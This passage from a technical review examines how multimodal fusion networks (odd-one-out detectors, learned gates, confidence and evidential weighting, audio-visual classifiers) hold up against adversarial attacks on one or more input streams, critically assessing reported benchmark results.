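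On EPIC-Kitchens, the defended network was slightly better than the undefended one at classifying verbs from clean inputs. Detecting the odd one out probably didn't cause this gain, because the gate and the latent ensemble layer improved by nearly as much. All three had extra training after the undefended network had finished.

For CMU-MOSI, the paper also compares the method with adversarial training of the whole network, encoders included:

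| Training | Clean | Voice attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 61.23 | 74.38 | 70.34 | 69.94 |
| Odd-one-out | 82.03 | 73.18 | 69.94 | 66.13 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from this that their method gains over 20 points of clean accuracy with a small loss of robustness. But in the first row, the network was right more often under attack than on clean data. Accuracy under a true worst-case attack can't be higher than clean accuracy, so the attacks in this test were either far too weak or used on different versions of the network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is more robust.

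### Does the network really find the bad stream?

Yang and colleagues measured how often the odd-one-out network gave the right verdict. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Task (streams) | Clean | First attacked | Second attacked | Third attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (frames, flow, sound) | 66.8 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 |
| KITTI (camera, lidar, stereo) | 96.2 | 93.5 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
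| CMU-MOSI (text, voice, video) | 94.8 | 86.4 | 95.3 | 91.2 |

On EPIC-Kitchens, the network wrongly flagged a third of clean inputs. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates there to weaker links between the streams, which make a mismatch harder to spot. The training mix may also contribute. Each clean example comes with three attacked versions, and all four count equally in the loss, so a network that is unsure will tend to classify an input as attacked.

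These false alarms reduced clean accuracy only slightly, because leaving out one clean stream lowers verb accuracy by only about 6 points on average. Doing so a third of the time should lower it by about 2 points. But the detections would be of little use as warnings. If one clip in a thousand were under attack, the network would raise about 400 false alarms for every attack it correctly identified.

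To test whether detection matters, Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy fell to zero whichever stream was attacked. On KITTI, the score for cars fell from 85.1 to 17.9 with the camera attacked and to below 2 with either depth map attacked. This is strong evidence that, on these two tasks, the defence depends on identifying the bad stream.

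The evidence is weaker on CMU-MOSI. With the voice attacked, the random version scored 74.48 per cent and the trained version 73.18. The trained version led by about 3 points when the text was attacked and by 8 when the video was. An undefended network scored 56.92 under the voice attack, so most of the improvement there must come from something other than detection, probably from training the fusion part on attacked examples. Detection looks more useful in the harder form of the task, which has seven levels of sentiment and where the trained version led by at least 5 points whichever stream was attacked.

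Yang and colleagues also tried giving the odd-one-out network the outputs of three single-stream models, such as box coordinates or scores for each verb, instead of features. This worked less well. When the frames were attacked, switching from features to outputs lowered detection on EPIC-Kitchens from 73.4 to 54.7 per cent and verb accuracy from 48.0 to 38.7 per cent. The features contain details about the scene that are missing from the outputs, and these details seem to help the network spot a mismatch.

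It is unclear whether the network really compares the streams. During training, the odd one out is always a stream that PGD has altered, and its features may be unusual enough to identify it without any comparison. The high detection rates on KITTI, where the streams overlap most, suggest that comparison plays a part. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't include, would swap in clean sound from another clip. That sound would be normal on its own, so the network could identify it only by comparing it with the picture.

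The trained part also isn't always small. On KITTI it has 6.8 million parameters, about 3 per cent of the total, and the frozen encoders have 201.1 million. On EPIC-Kitchens it has 57.9 million and the encoders have 30.8 million. The defence there trains nearly two thirds of the network adversarially, so it isn't much evidence that a small addition can protect a large model.

Stronger attacks may also have been possible. The attacks used only ten steps of PGD and were optimized only to raise the task loss. Once the odd-one-out network is nearly certain that the camera is bad, small changes to the image hardly affect the output, so PGD has little gradient to follow. An attacker could instead first find changes that the odd-one-out network classifies as clean, then search among those for one that causes a mistake. No one seems to have published a test of this kind or independently replicated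 the main results.

### When more than one stream is bad

The four outputs cover cases where at most one stream is altered, which is true of every attack in the experiments. If an attacker alters two streams so that they support the same wrong answer, the clean stream becomes the odd one out, and a defence that works as intended would discard it. Yang and colleagues list attacks on several streams as future work and say that these would require scaling up the method. Covering every combination of bad streams that leaves at least one intact would take seven branches for three streams and 31 for five.

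In two of the three benchmark tasks, an attack is quite likely to affect more than one stream. EPIC-Kitchens gets its three streams from only two sensors, a camera and a microphone. Optical flow is computed from the video frames, so someone who tampers with the camera will usually change both streams, and if the camera fails, both fail. On KITTI, the stereo depth map also comes from camera images. Yang and colleagues altered each stream separately after computing it, which an attacker with access to the software could do, but which would be harder for one who puts a sticker on a car.

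Coordinated attacks are also possible on physically separate sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulated an infrared projection that makes a camera detect a false object, together with a signal that adds a matching cluster of lidar points in the same place. The two sensors agree, so a consistency check has nothing to detect. Khan inserted the false data into recordings instead of building the equipment, so the study doesn't show how hard the attack would be to carry out on a road.

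Armory is a test-bed for attacks and defences. Its *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports results for a colour-and-depth detector in simulated street scenes, where an adversarial patch that changed both streams reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.90 to 0.50. A defence that the page doesn't name raised the score under attack to 0.57. That gain is far smaller than the ones Yang and colleagues reported for attacks on one stream, though the test set had only 20 examples.

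The odd-one-out design has no output for inputs where no stream can be trusted. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) describes a test that replaces one, two or all three streams of an input with content about something else. When all three are wrong, people judged in about 98 per cent of cases that the right response was to decline to answer. When two are wrong, the remaining stream is usually enough to answer correctly, partly because the test picks each replacement independently, so the false streams don't usually support each other as they would in a coordinated attack.

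### Consistency-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still compare streams, but most of the fusion methods among them have been tested only on accidental faults. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a fusion step that looks for inconsistent features and then tries to correct the faulty stream. One part of its training pushes clean and corrupted features apart to make faults easier to detect, and another pulls the corrected features back towards the clean ones. If this works, the network can keep using a stream that Yang and colleagues' method would leave out. But the faults in training are random, so an attacker could look for a change that the correction step makes worse.

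*Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) describes an object detector that uses signs of each stream's reliability to choose between several small networks, similar to the branches above. In a test with one stream removed, a simpler design with a separate branch for each stream kept 87.5 per cent of its clean performance, compared with 84.2 per cent for a mixture that weighted its networks equally. This supports keeping some branches free of the bad stream. The tests covered blur, low light and missing streams, none of which adapt to the routing.

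Forcing the streams to agree too closely could erase the information unique to each one. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) therefore limits how strongly training pushes the streams to agree, and reports that accuracy declines more smoothly when one stream is missing or noisy. Partly corrupted data from one sensor, a radio-tag reader, sometimes did more harm than having no data from it. This is a good reason for a fusion network to be able to drop a stream completely, even when there is no attacker.

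Other methods use consistency to detect malicious inputs to large multimodal models. FlowGuard, from *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), compares what a model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone and from both together. It learns what normal agreement looks like from harmless inputs, so unlike the odd-one-out network it doesn't need examples of attacks. FlowGuard cut the success rate of attacks it had not seen from over 90 per cent to under 15 per cent, and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 3 per cent. Its task is easier than the odd-one-out network's, because it flags a suspicious input but doesn't work out the right answer from the remaining stream. The unseen attacks were also not necessarily adaptive, meaning designed to evade FlowGuard.

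*Breaking the Illusion* (2025) describes a defence that needs no training. The defence uses generative models and a consensus step to counter attacks that move an image's features towards those of unrelated content. The paper reports much lower attack success rates on image and text tasks.

Leaving out an attacked stream also discards information that the other streams lack, some of which a robust encoder could still extract. *RLBind* (2025) reports that image accuracy for LanguageBind, a model that maps several kinds of input into shared features, fell from 74.07 to 2.84 per cent under an attack with a limit of 4/255. A first stage of robust training raised accuracy under attack to 21.07 per cent. A second stage, which aligns the features of different streams, improved robustness further and restored the clean accuracy lost in the first. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial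 Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses no odd-one-out detector. It adds a training penalty that is heaviest for the streams that are easiest to attack.

In their October 2026 study of camera–radar fusion, Zhou and colleagues still recommend consistency checks for future systems, although a camera–radar system lacks a third stream that could show which sensor is wrong when the two disagree.

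## Learned gates and confidence weights under attack

Many fusion networks give each stream a weight that depends on the input and should fall when the stream looks unreliable. This is simpler than an odd-one-out network, which has to learn explicitly which stream an attacker has altered. A gate computes the weight from the streams' features, while confidence-weighted fusion computes it from the confidence of each stream's own prediction. Both methods help with ordinary faults, but they can make matters worse under attack, because an attacker can change the weights by changing the input.

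### Inside a gated detector

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network*, built a gated detector that draws two-dimensional boxes from a camera image and a lidar image. Each sensor has its own encoder, and the network fuses their feature maps, F₁ and F₂, at six different layers. At each one, the gate works as follows:

1. Stack the two sets of features: F = [F₁, F₂].
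2. Compute a map of weights for each sensor: w₁ = σ(C₁ ∗ F + b₁) and w₂ = σ(C₂ ∗ F + b₂).
3. Multiply F₁ by w₁ and F₂ by w₂ at every position.
4. Stack the results and mix them with another convolution.

Here C₁ and C₂ are small learned filters, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and each depends on the features of both sensors. In *DMLDroid* (2025), an Android malware detector, by contrast, each stream's weight depends only on that stream's own features.

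Kim and colleagues trained the detector on randomly damaged inputs. They blanked an image, covered objects with a black box, over-brightened part of the scene, added noise, or left everything alone. (The lidar image received only the first two kinds of damage.) They gave the same training to a network with all its weights fixed at 1. These are the average precision scores for moderately difficult cars on KITTI:

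| Test input | Gate | Weights fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 90.31 | 87.01 |
| Camera blank | 78.12 | 74.30 |
| Camera partly covered | 88.12 | 78.52 |
| Camera noisy | 80.15 | 75.13 |
| Lidar blank | 90.29 | 88.10 |

The smaller gaps could each be a single step in KITTI's old scoring method, but the gate clearly responded to the damage. When the camera image was blank, the gate gave it an average weight close to zero in the first fused layer, and when a black box covered part of the image, the weights fell only in that region. Gating helped most on a set of indoor scenes, where the gated detector scored 32.69 with a blank depth image and the ungated one scored 12.03.

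In a rough comparison, the gated detector did slightly better than using only the working sensor. Kim and colleagues also merged the boxes from separate camera and lidar detectors, which scored 89.27 with the lidar blank and 77.83 with the camera blank. The first figure is identical to their camera-only score, so the second is probably the lidar-only score. But when they tested the gated detector on noise it had not been trained on, it scored only 73.34. That was still higher than the ungated network's 66.52, but discarding the camera would have worked better.

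Gates are still used for camera–lidar detection. For example, *AG-Fusion* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gated detector and reports gains on difficult industrial scenes, but it doesn't test any attacks.

### When confidence is misleading

Confidence-weighted fusion usually applies to the outputs of separate models. Suppose there are two possible answers and a stream gives the right one a margin of m. The stream's confidence in whichever answer it prefers is 1/(1 + e^−|m|), and the network averages the streams' outputs, weighted by these confidences.

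Suppose a clean stream has a margin of +2 and a confidence of 0.88, while a blurred stream has a margin of −0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. The plain average of the margins is +0.75 and the confidence-weighted average is +0.96, so weighting reduces the influence of the blurred stream. *UNO* (2019) uses this idea to handle faults that nobody anticipated, flattening a stream's predicted probabilities when the stream is unusually uncertain compared with the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026), a network trained on noisy examples gave a waveform and its spectrogram weights near 0.5 when both were clean. Adding noise to either one shifted the weight to the other.

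An attacker, however, can push a stream towards a wrong answer until it looks certain. If the attacked stream has a margin of −6, its confidence is 0.998, and the weighted average is

(0.88 × 2 − 0.998 × 6) / (0.88 + 0.998) ≈ −2.25

The plain average is −2, so weighting has made the error larger. Weights that respond more sharply to confidence do more harm. If each weight is 1/(1 − confidence), where 1 − confidence is 0.12 for the clean stream and 0.0025 for the attacked one, the result is about −5.8 and the clean stream gets only about 2% of the weight.

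Real attacks produce confident errors. In *SoundBreak*, one attack on the sound changed 96 per cent of a three-stream model's answers, while the model's average confidence fell only from 0.930 to 0.850. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested a rule that has a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. The error rate, averaged over stricter and looser versions of the rule, rose from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack, and using the rule became worse than not using it. Neither experiment involved fusion weights, but both undermine the assumption behind them that confidence indicates reliability.

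Learned gates have the same weakness. If the camera contributes w × m to the result, a small change to the image shifts that contribution by

w × (change in m) + m × (change in w)

A low weight reduces the first term, but an attacker following the gradient can use the second term to raise the weight again. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) proves that lowering an unreliable stream's weight shrinks the effect of altering that stream, but the proof holds the weights fixed. The robustness bound in *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also uses the same weights before and after a stream is altered.

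### Raising the bad stream's weight

The most direct findings come from evidential fusion, in which each stream produces an amount of evidence for every answer. With K possible answers, a stream's uncertainty is K divided by the sum of K and its total evidence. Dempster's rule then combines the streams' beliefs, discarding the parts that conflict and rescaling the rest.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and a clean stream has 8 units of evidence for the right one, which gives a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. An attacked stream has 98 units for the wrong answer, so its belief is 0.98 and its uncertainty 0.02. Dempster's rule gives the wrong answer a belief of 0.91 and the right one 0.07. The combined uncertainty is just under 0.02, lower than either stream's, even though the streams support opposite answers.

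Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, tested methods of this kind with ten steps of PGD on one randomly chosen stream. TMC and ECML use evidence, while QMF and PDF use other measures of uncertainty or confidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent for recognising 68 people from their faces (PIE) and 15 kinds of scene:

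| Method | PIE, clean | PIE, attacked | Scene, clean | Scene, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 91.85 | 17.79 | 67.71 | 18.19 |
| ECML | 93.68 | 41.62 | 73.20 | 6.67 |
| QMF | 88.82 | 18.82 | 65.24 | 7.47 |
| PDF | 90.88 | 11.28 | 69.61 | 11.33 |

On PIE, ECML's estimated uncertainty was lower under attack than on clean data, the opposite of what the fusion rule needs. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the weighting, because it didn't include an unweighted average for comparison. The streams were different descriptions of a single image, such as its brightness and texture, and an attacker working through a real camera would usually alter all of them.

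### Suppressing a good stream

An attacker can also lower the weight of a stream they haven't altered. In Kim and colleagues' detector, the lidar's weight depends partly on the camera's features. Suppose a positive total gives the right answer, the lidar contributes +2, and an altered camera image contributes −1. With both weights at 1, the total is +1, which is still right. If the altered image also lowers the lidar's weight to 0.3, the total becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is wrong. A gate like the one in *DMLDroid* avoids this because the camera can't affect the lidar's weight, but for the same reason the gate can't use disagreement between the streams as a warning.

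Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this kind of suppression in *Drift with Devil*, an attack on the system that Baidu's Apollo self-driving software uses to locate the car. The software combines GPS and lidar positions in a Kalman filter, a standard formula that weights measurements by their uncertainty. In one dimension, the weight on a new measurement is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the current position estimate and R is the variance reported for the measurement. The filter also rejects outliers, which are measurements too far from its current estimate.

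The attacker broadcasts false GPS signals with a normal level of reported uncertainty. Shen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most damaging sequences of ten GPS readings and found that fusion gave protection most of the time. On a four-minute recording from a real drive, 76 per cent of the sequences couldn't move the position estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to push the car off a local road. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, none moved it by more than 0.08 metres.

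But 14 per cent of the attack sequences on the real drive moved the estimate by more than 2 metres. These attacks began when the filter and the lidar positioning were unusually uncertain, so the filter gave the false GPS more weight. As the estimate moved, the correct lidar readings became outliers and the filter rejected them. Shen and colleagues built an attack on this finding that first probes for a vulnerable period, then increases the GPS error exponentially. In tests on six recordings of sensor data, with two minutes and the best settings for each recording, the attack would have driven the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and onto the wrong side in at least 91 per cent. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings in advance, the success rates were 84 and 81 per cent.

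### Attacks on routers

In a mixture of experts, a gate called a router decides which of several small networks, called experts, will process an input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) reports that PGD changed a large share of the expert choices in an image classifier, yet the classifier stayed more accurate than a comparable model without experts. The paper suggests this is because experts give similar outputs for inputs near the border between them.

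The experts can be more vulnerable than the router. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), 76 per cent of attacks failed to change the routing, but more than half of those still caused a misclassification. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025), accuracy stayed above 50 per cent under attacks computed on the router, while the experts were much more vulnerable to attacks computed on them.

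These classifiers had a single input stream, so every expert received the altered image. In a fusion network, the router could choose between a branch that uses the attacked camera and one that leaves it out. Those branches would give different outputs, so a routing mistake would probably do more harm. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) supports this in a simple theoretical model, where specialised experts can resist noise better than a single dense model when the routing is right, but may do worse when it is wrong.

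### What the repairs cost

The best-tested fix is to train the gate on adaptive attacks. In the three-stream tests by Yang and colleagues, a gate trained this way was far more robust than undefended fusion but less robust than the odd-one-out network. The training slightly reduced accuracy on clean KITTI data.

Wang, Duan and colleagues combined training on attacked data with several other changes in a method called RDML. It reached 88.97 per cent accuracy on PIE under attack, but its weighting step contributed little. Removing that step lowered accuracy only to 87.79 per cent, while removing the initial training on attacked data, which also disables the weighting, lowered it to 51.62 per cent. The reported robustness needs further checking because accuracy rose to 94.26 per cent when the attack could make changes about three times as large. A larger limit still allows every smaller change,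 so accuracy could not have risen if the search had found the worst case. They report no attack designed around the defence. It is also unclear how much accuracy the method loses on clean data, since they seem to have trained separate models for the clean and attacked tests.

Capping each stream's influence is simpler. If three streams have margins of +2, +2 and −10, limiting each margin to between −3 and +3 changes the average from −2 to +0.33, which makes the prediction correct. With only two streams, at +2 and −6, the same cap gives an average of −0.5, and a tighter cap can at best produce a tie. Capping can also cause an error when one clean stream has most of the information. For example, margins of +6, −2 and −2 average +0.67 before capping and −0.33 after.

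Apollo's outlier test is a cap of this kind. It seems to do little harm in normal driving, where the system's published error was about 5 centimetres, but the attack by Shen and colleagues overcame it. The test accepts a measurement up to 1.96 × √(P + R) from the current estimate, so the largest shift it allows in one step is 1.96 × P/√(P + R). The cap therefore loosens as the estimate becomes less certain. If R is 1, raising P from 1 to 9 increases the largest shift from 1.4 to 5.6. A fixed cap wouldn't loosen, but it would also slow the correction of ordinary errors.

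Recalibrating confidence on attacked data cannot give the stream with the larger margin less weight than the other if the network uses one rising curve to convert margins into confidence for both streams. Dividing the margins of +2 and −6 by 3 before computing confidence gives weights of 0.66 and 0.88, and the weighted average of the original margins falls from −2.25 to −2.57. Flattening the curve completely only recovers the plain average of −2, and it loses the benefit of weighting on blurred inputs. A separate curve for each stream could do better, but only if the designer knows which stream is likely to be attacked.

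Attackers can also target calibration. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made image classifiers much too confident or not confident enough without changing their answers. Existing defences and recalibration methods gave limited protection. Checking calibration on clean data wouldn't expose the problem. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can have identical accuracy and calibration under test conditions and still differ in accuracy under other conditions. Their example is a model that relies on a feature whose value is always zero during testing.

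Taking the median of the margins avoids confidence weights. Its protection against one bad stream in three follows from arithmetic, so it holds even if the attacker knows the rule. It also doesn't depend on how well a particular search for attacks performed. With two streams, the median is the average, so this protection disappears. Like capping, the median also loses information when one clean stream is much more informative than the others.

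## Audio-visual recognition when sound or image is attacked

A video clip with sound has only two streams, so a median or a vote can't settle a disagreement between them. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, tested what happens when an attacker alters one or both. Their network identified the event in a clip, such as someone playing the cello. When only the sound was attacked, it did far worse than a network that used only the image.

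### One frame and six seconds of sound

The network receives six seconds of sound and the video frame from the middle of it. Separate encoders turn each input into 512 features, which the network concatenates, and a final layer computes a score for every event. Tian and Xu trained it on MIT-MUSIC, a set of 520 solo performances on 11 instruments, and on Kinetics-Sounds. The MIT-MUSIC test set has 104 videos, so each accounts for about one percentage point of accuracy. The Kinetics-Sounds test set has 3,103 clips.

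One of their attacks was ten steps of PGD, with a limit of 0.12 on the change to each value in one stream. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Network | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Combined, no attack | 88.46 | 72.42 |
| Image only, no attack | 81.73 | 66.08 |
| Sound only, no attack | 59.62 | 35.99 |
| Combined, sound attacked | 13.46 | 6.22 |
| Combined, image attacked | 1.92 | 1.90 |

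The combined network does much worse than a network that leaves out the attacked stream. When the sound was attacked on MIT-MUSIC, the combined network recognised 14 of the 104 performances, while the image-only network recognised 85 from the same clean frames.

The same-attack comparison needs single-stream networks under attack, which Tian and Xu tested with FGSM and MIM but not with PGD. MIM, the momentum iterative method, works like PGD but follows a running average of the gradients, and it did at least as much damage as PGD to the combined network. These are the MIM results with a limit of 0.06:

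| Data and attacked stream | Combined | Attacked stream alone | Leave-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, sound | 20.19 | 0.00 | 81.73 |
| MIT-MUSIC, image | 16.35 | 11.54 | 59.62 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, sound | 11.18 | 0.10 | 66.08 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, image | 9.63 | 5.77 | 35.99 |

The combined network scores higher in all four same-attack comparisons. Its lead in the second row is only five videos, but its lead on the much larger Kinetics-Sounds test is similar. The intact stream therefore helps, but the combined network still falls far short of the leave-out score.

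This advantage disappeared when MIM altered both streams. The combined network then scored 0.00 on MIT-MUSIC and 0.32 on Kinetics-Sounds, lower than an image-only network under attack.

### Does it matter how the streams combine?

Tian and Xu compared five ways of fusing sound and image features on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM attacks with a limit of 0.06. In the formulas, a stands for the sound features, v for the image features, α for a learned layer, and σ for the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

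| Fusion | Formula | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + v | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | [a, v] | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | α(a)·v + a | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | σ(a)·v + σ(v)·a | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenation | [σ(a)·v, σ(v)·a] | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

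When one stream was attacked, none of the five fusion methods reached the score obtained by leaving that stream out. Concatenation did best overall, and Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams during fusion makes a network less robust.

That can't explain the gap between the first two rows. After concatenation, the final layer multiplies the sound features by one set of weights and the image features by another, then adds the results. Summing the features first is equivalent to using the same weights for both. The streams interact equally little in the two designs, so concatenation's advantage probably comes from its separate weights.

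The gates were unlikely to help. Both encoders end by setting negative features to zero, and σ of a nonnegative number is at least one half, so these gates can never reduce a stream below half strength. The gate on the image also depends only on the sound, so an attacker can rescale intact image features by changing the sound.

The same thing happened in a network that Tian and Xu trained to find the source of a sound within the frame. The network weights each region by how well its features match the sound. In their examples, attacking only the sound made the network highlight the wrong region. Tian and Xu show pictures of these failures but don't measure how often they occur.

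### Separating the features, then cleaning them

The defence that Tian and Xu propose has two parts. One changes the training loss:

loss = (classification loss) + cos(a, v)

The second term is the cosine similarity between the sound and image features of the same clip, so training pushes them apart. Although the two streams show the same event, Tian and Xu argue that forcing their features together would erase what each adds to the other. They expect separation to give each event a tight cluster of features within each stream, so an attacker would have to move a feature further to reach another event's cluster.

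Any protection from separating the sound and image features must come from a side effect on the encoders, not from the separation itself. Shuffling the order of the 512 sound features and rearranging the final layer's weights to match would change their similarity to the image features but leave every prediction the same, with or without an attack. Tian and Xu's plots show tighter feature clusters, especially for the images, which supports their explanation.

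The other part is a memory bank for each stream. The sound bank, M, is a table of sound features from clean training clips. When a new feature a arrives, the network looks for a mixture of a few stored features that comes close to it:

minimise over c: ‖a − Mc‖² + 0.1 × Σ|cₖ|

The entries of c set how much of each stored feature to use, and the last term pushes most of them to zero. The mixture Mc then serves as a cleaned version of a. The sound bank uses nothing from the image, unlike the reconstruction methods for missing streams.

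Cleaning works if the attack makes a feature unlike any clean feature. But the bank presumably contains features from every instrument, so if the attacker moves a cello's features close to a guitar's, the bank can rebuild convincing guitar features. Tian and Xu also found that averaging the cleaned and original features worked better than using the cleaned ones alone, so half of the attack's shift remains even when the bank removes all of it from the cleaned features.

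These are the results on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM with a limit of 0.06:

| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Separation only | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
| Memory banks only | 89.42 | 53.85 | 50.00 | 20.19 |
| Both parts | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |
| Leave-out | – | 81.73 | 59.62 | – |

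The full defence helped against every attack without lowering clean accuracy, but it still scored below the leave-out baseline. Most of the gain under sound attacks came from separating the features. Training them to be similar instead gave almost no protection against attacks on one stream, with scores of 52.88 and 45.19.

### How hard was the test?

Tian and Xu report two sets of FGSM scores for the undefended network because they used different limits when attacking a single stream. In the comparison of attack methods, the limit was 0.12, and the network scored 50.00 with the sound attacked and 25.00 with the image attacked. In the comparison of defences, the limit was 0.06, and the network scored 51.92 and 45.19. The score with both streams attacked is 15.38 in each comparison because the limit was 0.06 per stream both times. Tian and Xu therefore tested the defence against a single-step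 attack with a limit that left even the undefended network at 45 per cent on altered images.

An appendix reports results for the defence against ten steps of MIM at the same limit. On MIT-MUSIC, the defended network scored 64.42 with the sound attacked and 27.88 with the image attacked, much better than the undefended network's 20.19 and 16.35. However, the defended network's score under image attacks was about half its score under FGSM. On Kinetics-Sounds, the defended network scored 44.72 with the sound attacked and 16.04 with the image attacked.

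Tian and Xu didn't run PGD against the defence, but MIM is a reasonable substitute, given how well it did against the undefended network. A bigger uncertainty is whether the attack was adaptive. The separation loss only affects training, so any attack on the trained network already accounts for it. The memory banks are an extra step at test time, and Tian and Xu don't say whether the attacker's gradients passed through them. This was possible, because the method that solves for the mixture is differentiable. If the gradients didn't pass through the banks, the banks may protect less than the results suggest.

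A later test used a stronger attack. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, altered both streams of networks trained on Kinetics-Sounds, with full access to each network. Their attack looks for changes whose effect stays steady over time, and it also pushes the sound and image features apart. The methods based on adversarial training did clearly better than the others, by 10.9 per cent, and the others included Tian and Xu's feature learning. (The label that Zhang and colleagues use for it suggests the separation loss, possibly without the memory banks.)

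This attack may have been relatively mild for Tian and Xu's network, because one of the attack's two special objectives is to separate features that the defence has already separated.

Adversarial training on video takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to alter every frame. Zhang and colleagues cut each clip into segments, compute one change from a sample of the frames in each segment, and apply it to the whole segment. They also vary the difficulty of the attacks in cycles. Their method was 2.28 per cent more robust on average than the next-best method, CRMT with adversarial training. Since the attacks altered both streams, the results don't show how either method handles an attack on only one stream.

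### Ignoring the sound as a shortcut

Tian and Xu noticed that a network can look robust by relying on one stream. They first averaged accuracy over attacks on sound, on image and on both. By this measure, an image-only network scored 34.50 on Kinetics-Sounds under FGSM, well above the 23.61 of the undefended combined network. Most of its advantage comes from the sound attack, which can't affect it.

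PCL, an earlier defence for image classifiers, behaved in much the same way. It pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. On MIT-MUSIC, its score fell only from 83.65 to 81.73 when the attacker altered the sound, and its scores were almost equal whether the attacker altered the image alone or both inputs. The network had apparently learned to make little use of the sound.

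To penalise this, Tian and Xu propose a relative improvement score:

RI = (clean + attack average, with defence) − (clean + attack average, without defence)

An image-only network has lower clean accuracy than a combined one, which reduces its RI. Under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC this works as intended, with an RI of −9.29 for the image-only network and +20.83 for the full defence. But RI weights clean accuracy and the attack average equally, so a large enough gain on the sound attack can offset the loss of clean accuracy. Under MIM on MIT-MUSIC, the image-only network loses 6.73 points of clean accuracy and gains 22.76 on the attack average, for an RI of +16.03. On Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, PCL has a higher RI than Tian and Xu's defence (19.44 to 15.45).

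The worse of the two single-source scores would be a stricter measure. Under MIM on MIT-MUSIC, it is 11.54 for the image-only network, 16.35 with no defence, 17.31 for PCL and 27.88 for the full defence. The full defence therefore did more than shift the network's reliance to the image, since that alone would have made image attacks more damaging. On Kinetics-Sounds, however, PCL still leads by 20.26 to 16.04. Its image encoder seems more robust there, which is a real advantage even though PCL makes little use of the sound.

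### A proof that one attacked stream can be enough

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, argue that a multimodal network is not necessarily more robust than a single-stream one. For a given clip, they define a stream's threshold as the size of attack needed to change the answer of a classifier that uses only that stream. Their theorem is that, for at least one clip, an attack on one stream no larger than that stream's threshold breaks the fusion network.

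The proof uses a fusion network that adds a sound score to an image score, and a clip on which the two disagree. Suppose the sound gives the right answer a margin of +3 and the image gives it −2. The total is +1, so the fusion network is right. An attacker has to lower the sound's margin by 3 to defeat the sound-only classifier, but only by a little over 1 to defeat the fusion network. The sound's margin changes continuously as the attack grows, so it must fall below +2, where the fusion network fails, before the attack is large enough to defeat the sound-only classifier.

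If the image had agreed with the sound, with a margin of +2, the total would be +5 and the attacker would have to lower the sound's margin by more than 5, so fusion would be more robust than sound alone. The theorem doesn't establish how often the streams disagree, so it can't show that fusion is less robust on average. The proof also covers only a fusion network that adds the single-stream scores unchanged, while a trained network could weight them differently. Leaving out the attacked sound wouldn't help with this clip, because the image-only classifier already gets it wrong.

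Li and colleagues present their experiments as support for the theorem, but the averages point the other way. They trained on AudioSet, which has about two million ten-second clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound, and attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The scores are mean average precision:

| Network | No attack | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.383 | 0.183 | – | – |
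| Fusion | 0.427 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.182 |
| Fusion with mix-up | 0.424 | – | – | 0.234 |
| Fusion with adversarial training | 0.397 | – | – | 0.199 |

When the sound was attacked, fusion scored 0.310, well above the sound-only network's 0.183 under the same attack. When the image was attacked, fusion scored 0.339, below the 0.383 from sound alone. Attacking both streams removed the benefit of fusion.

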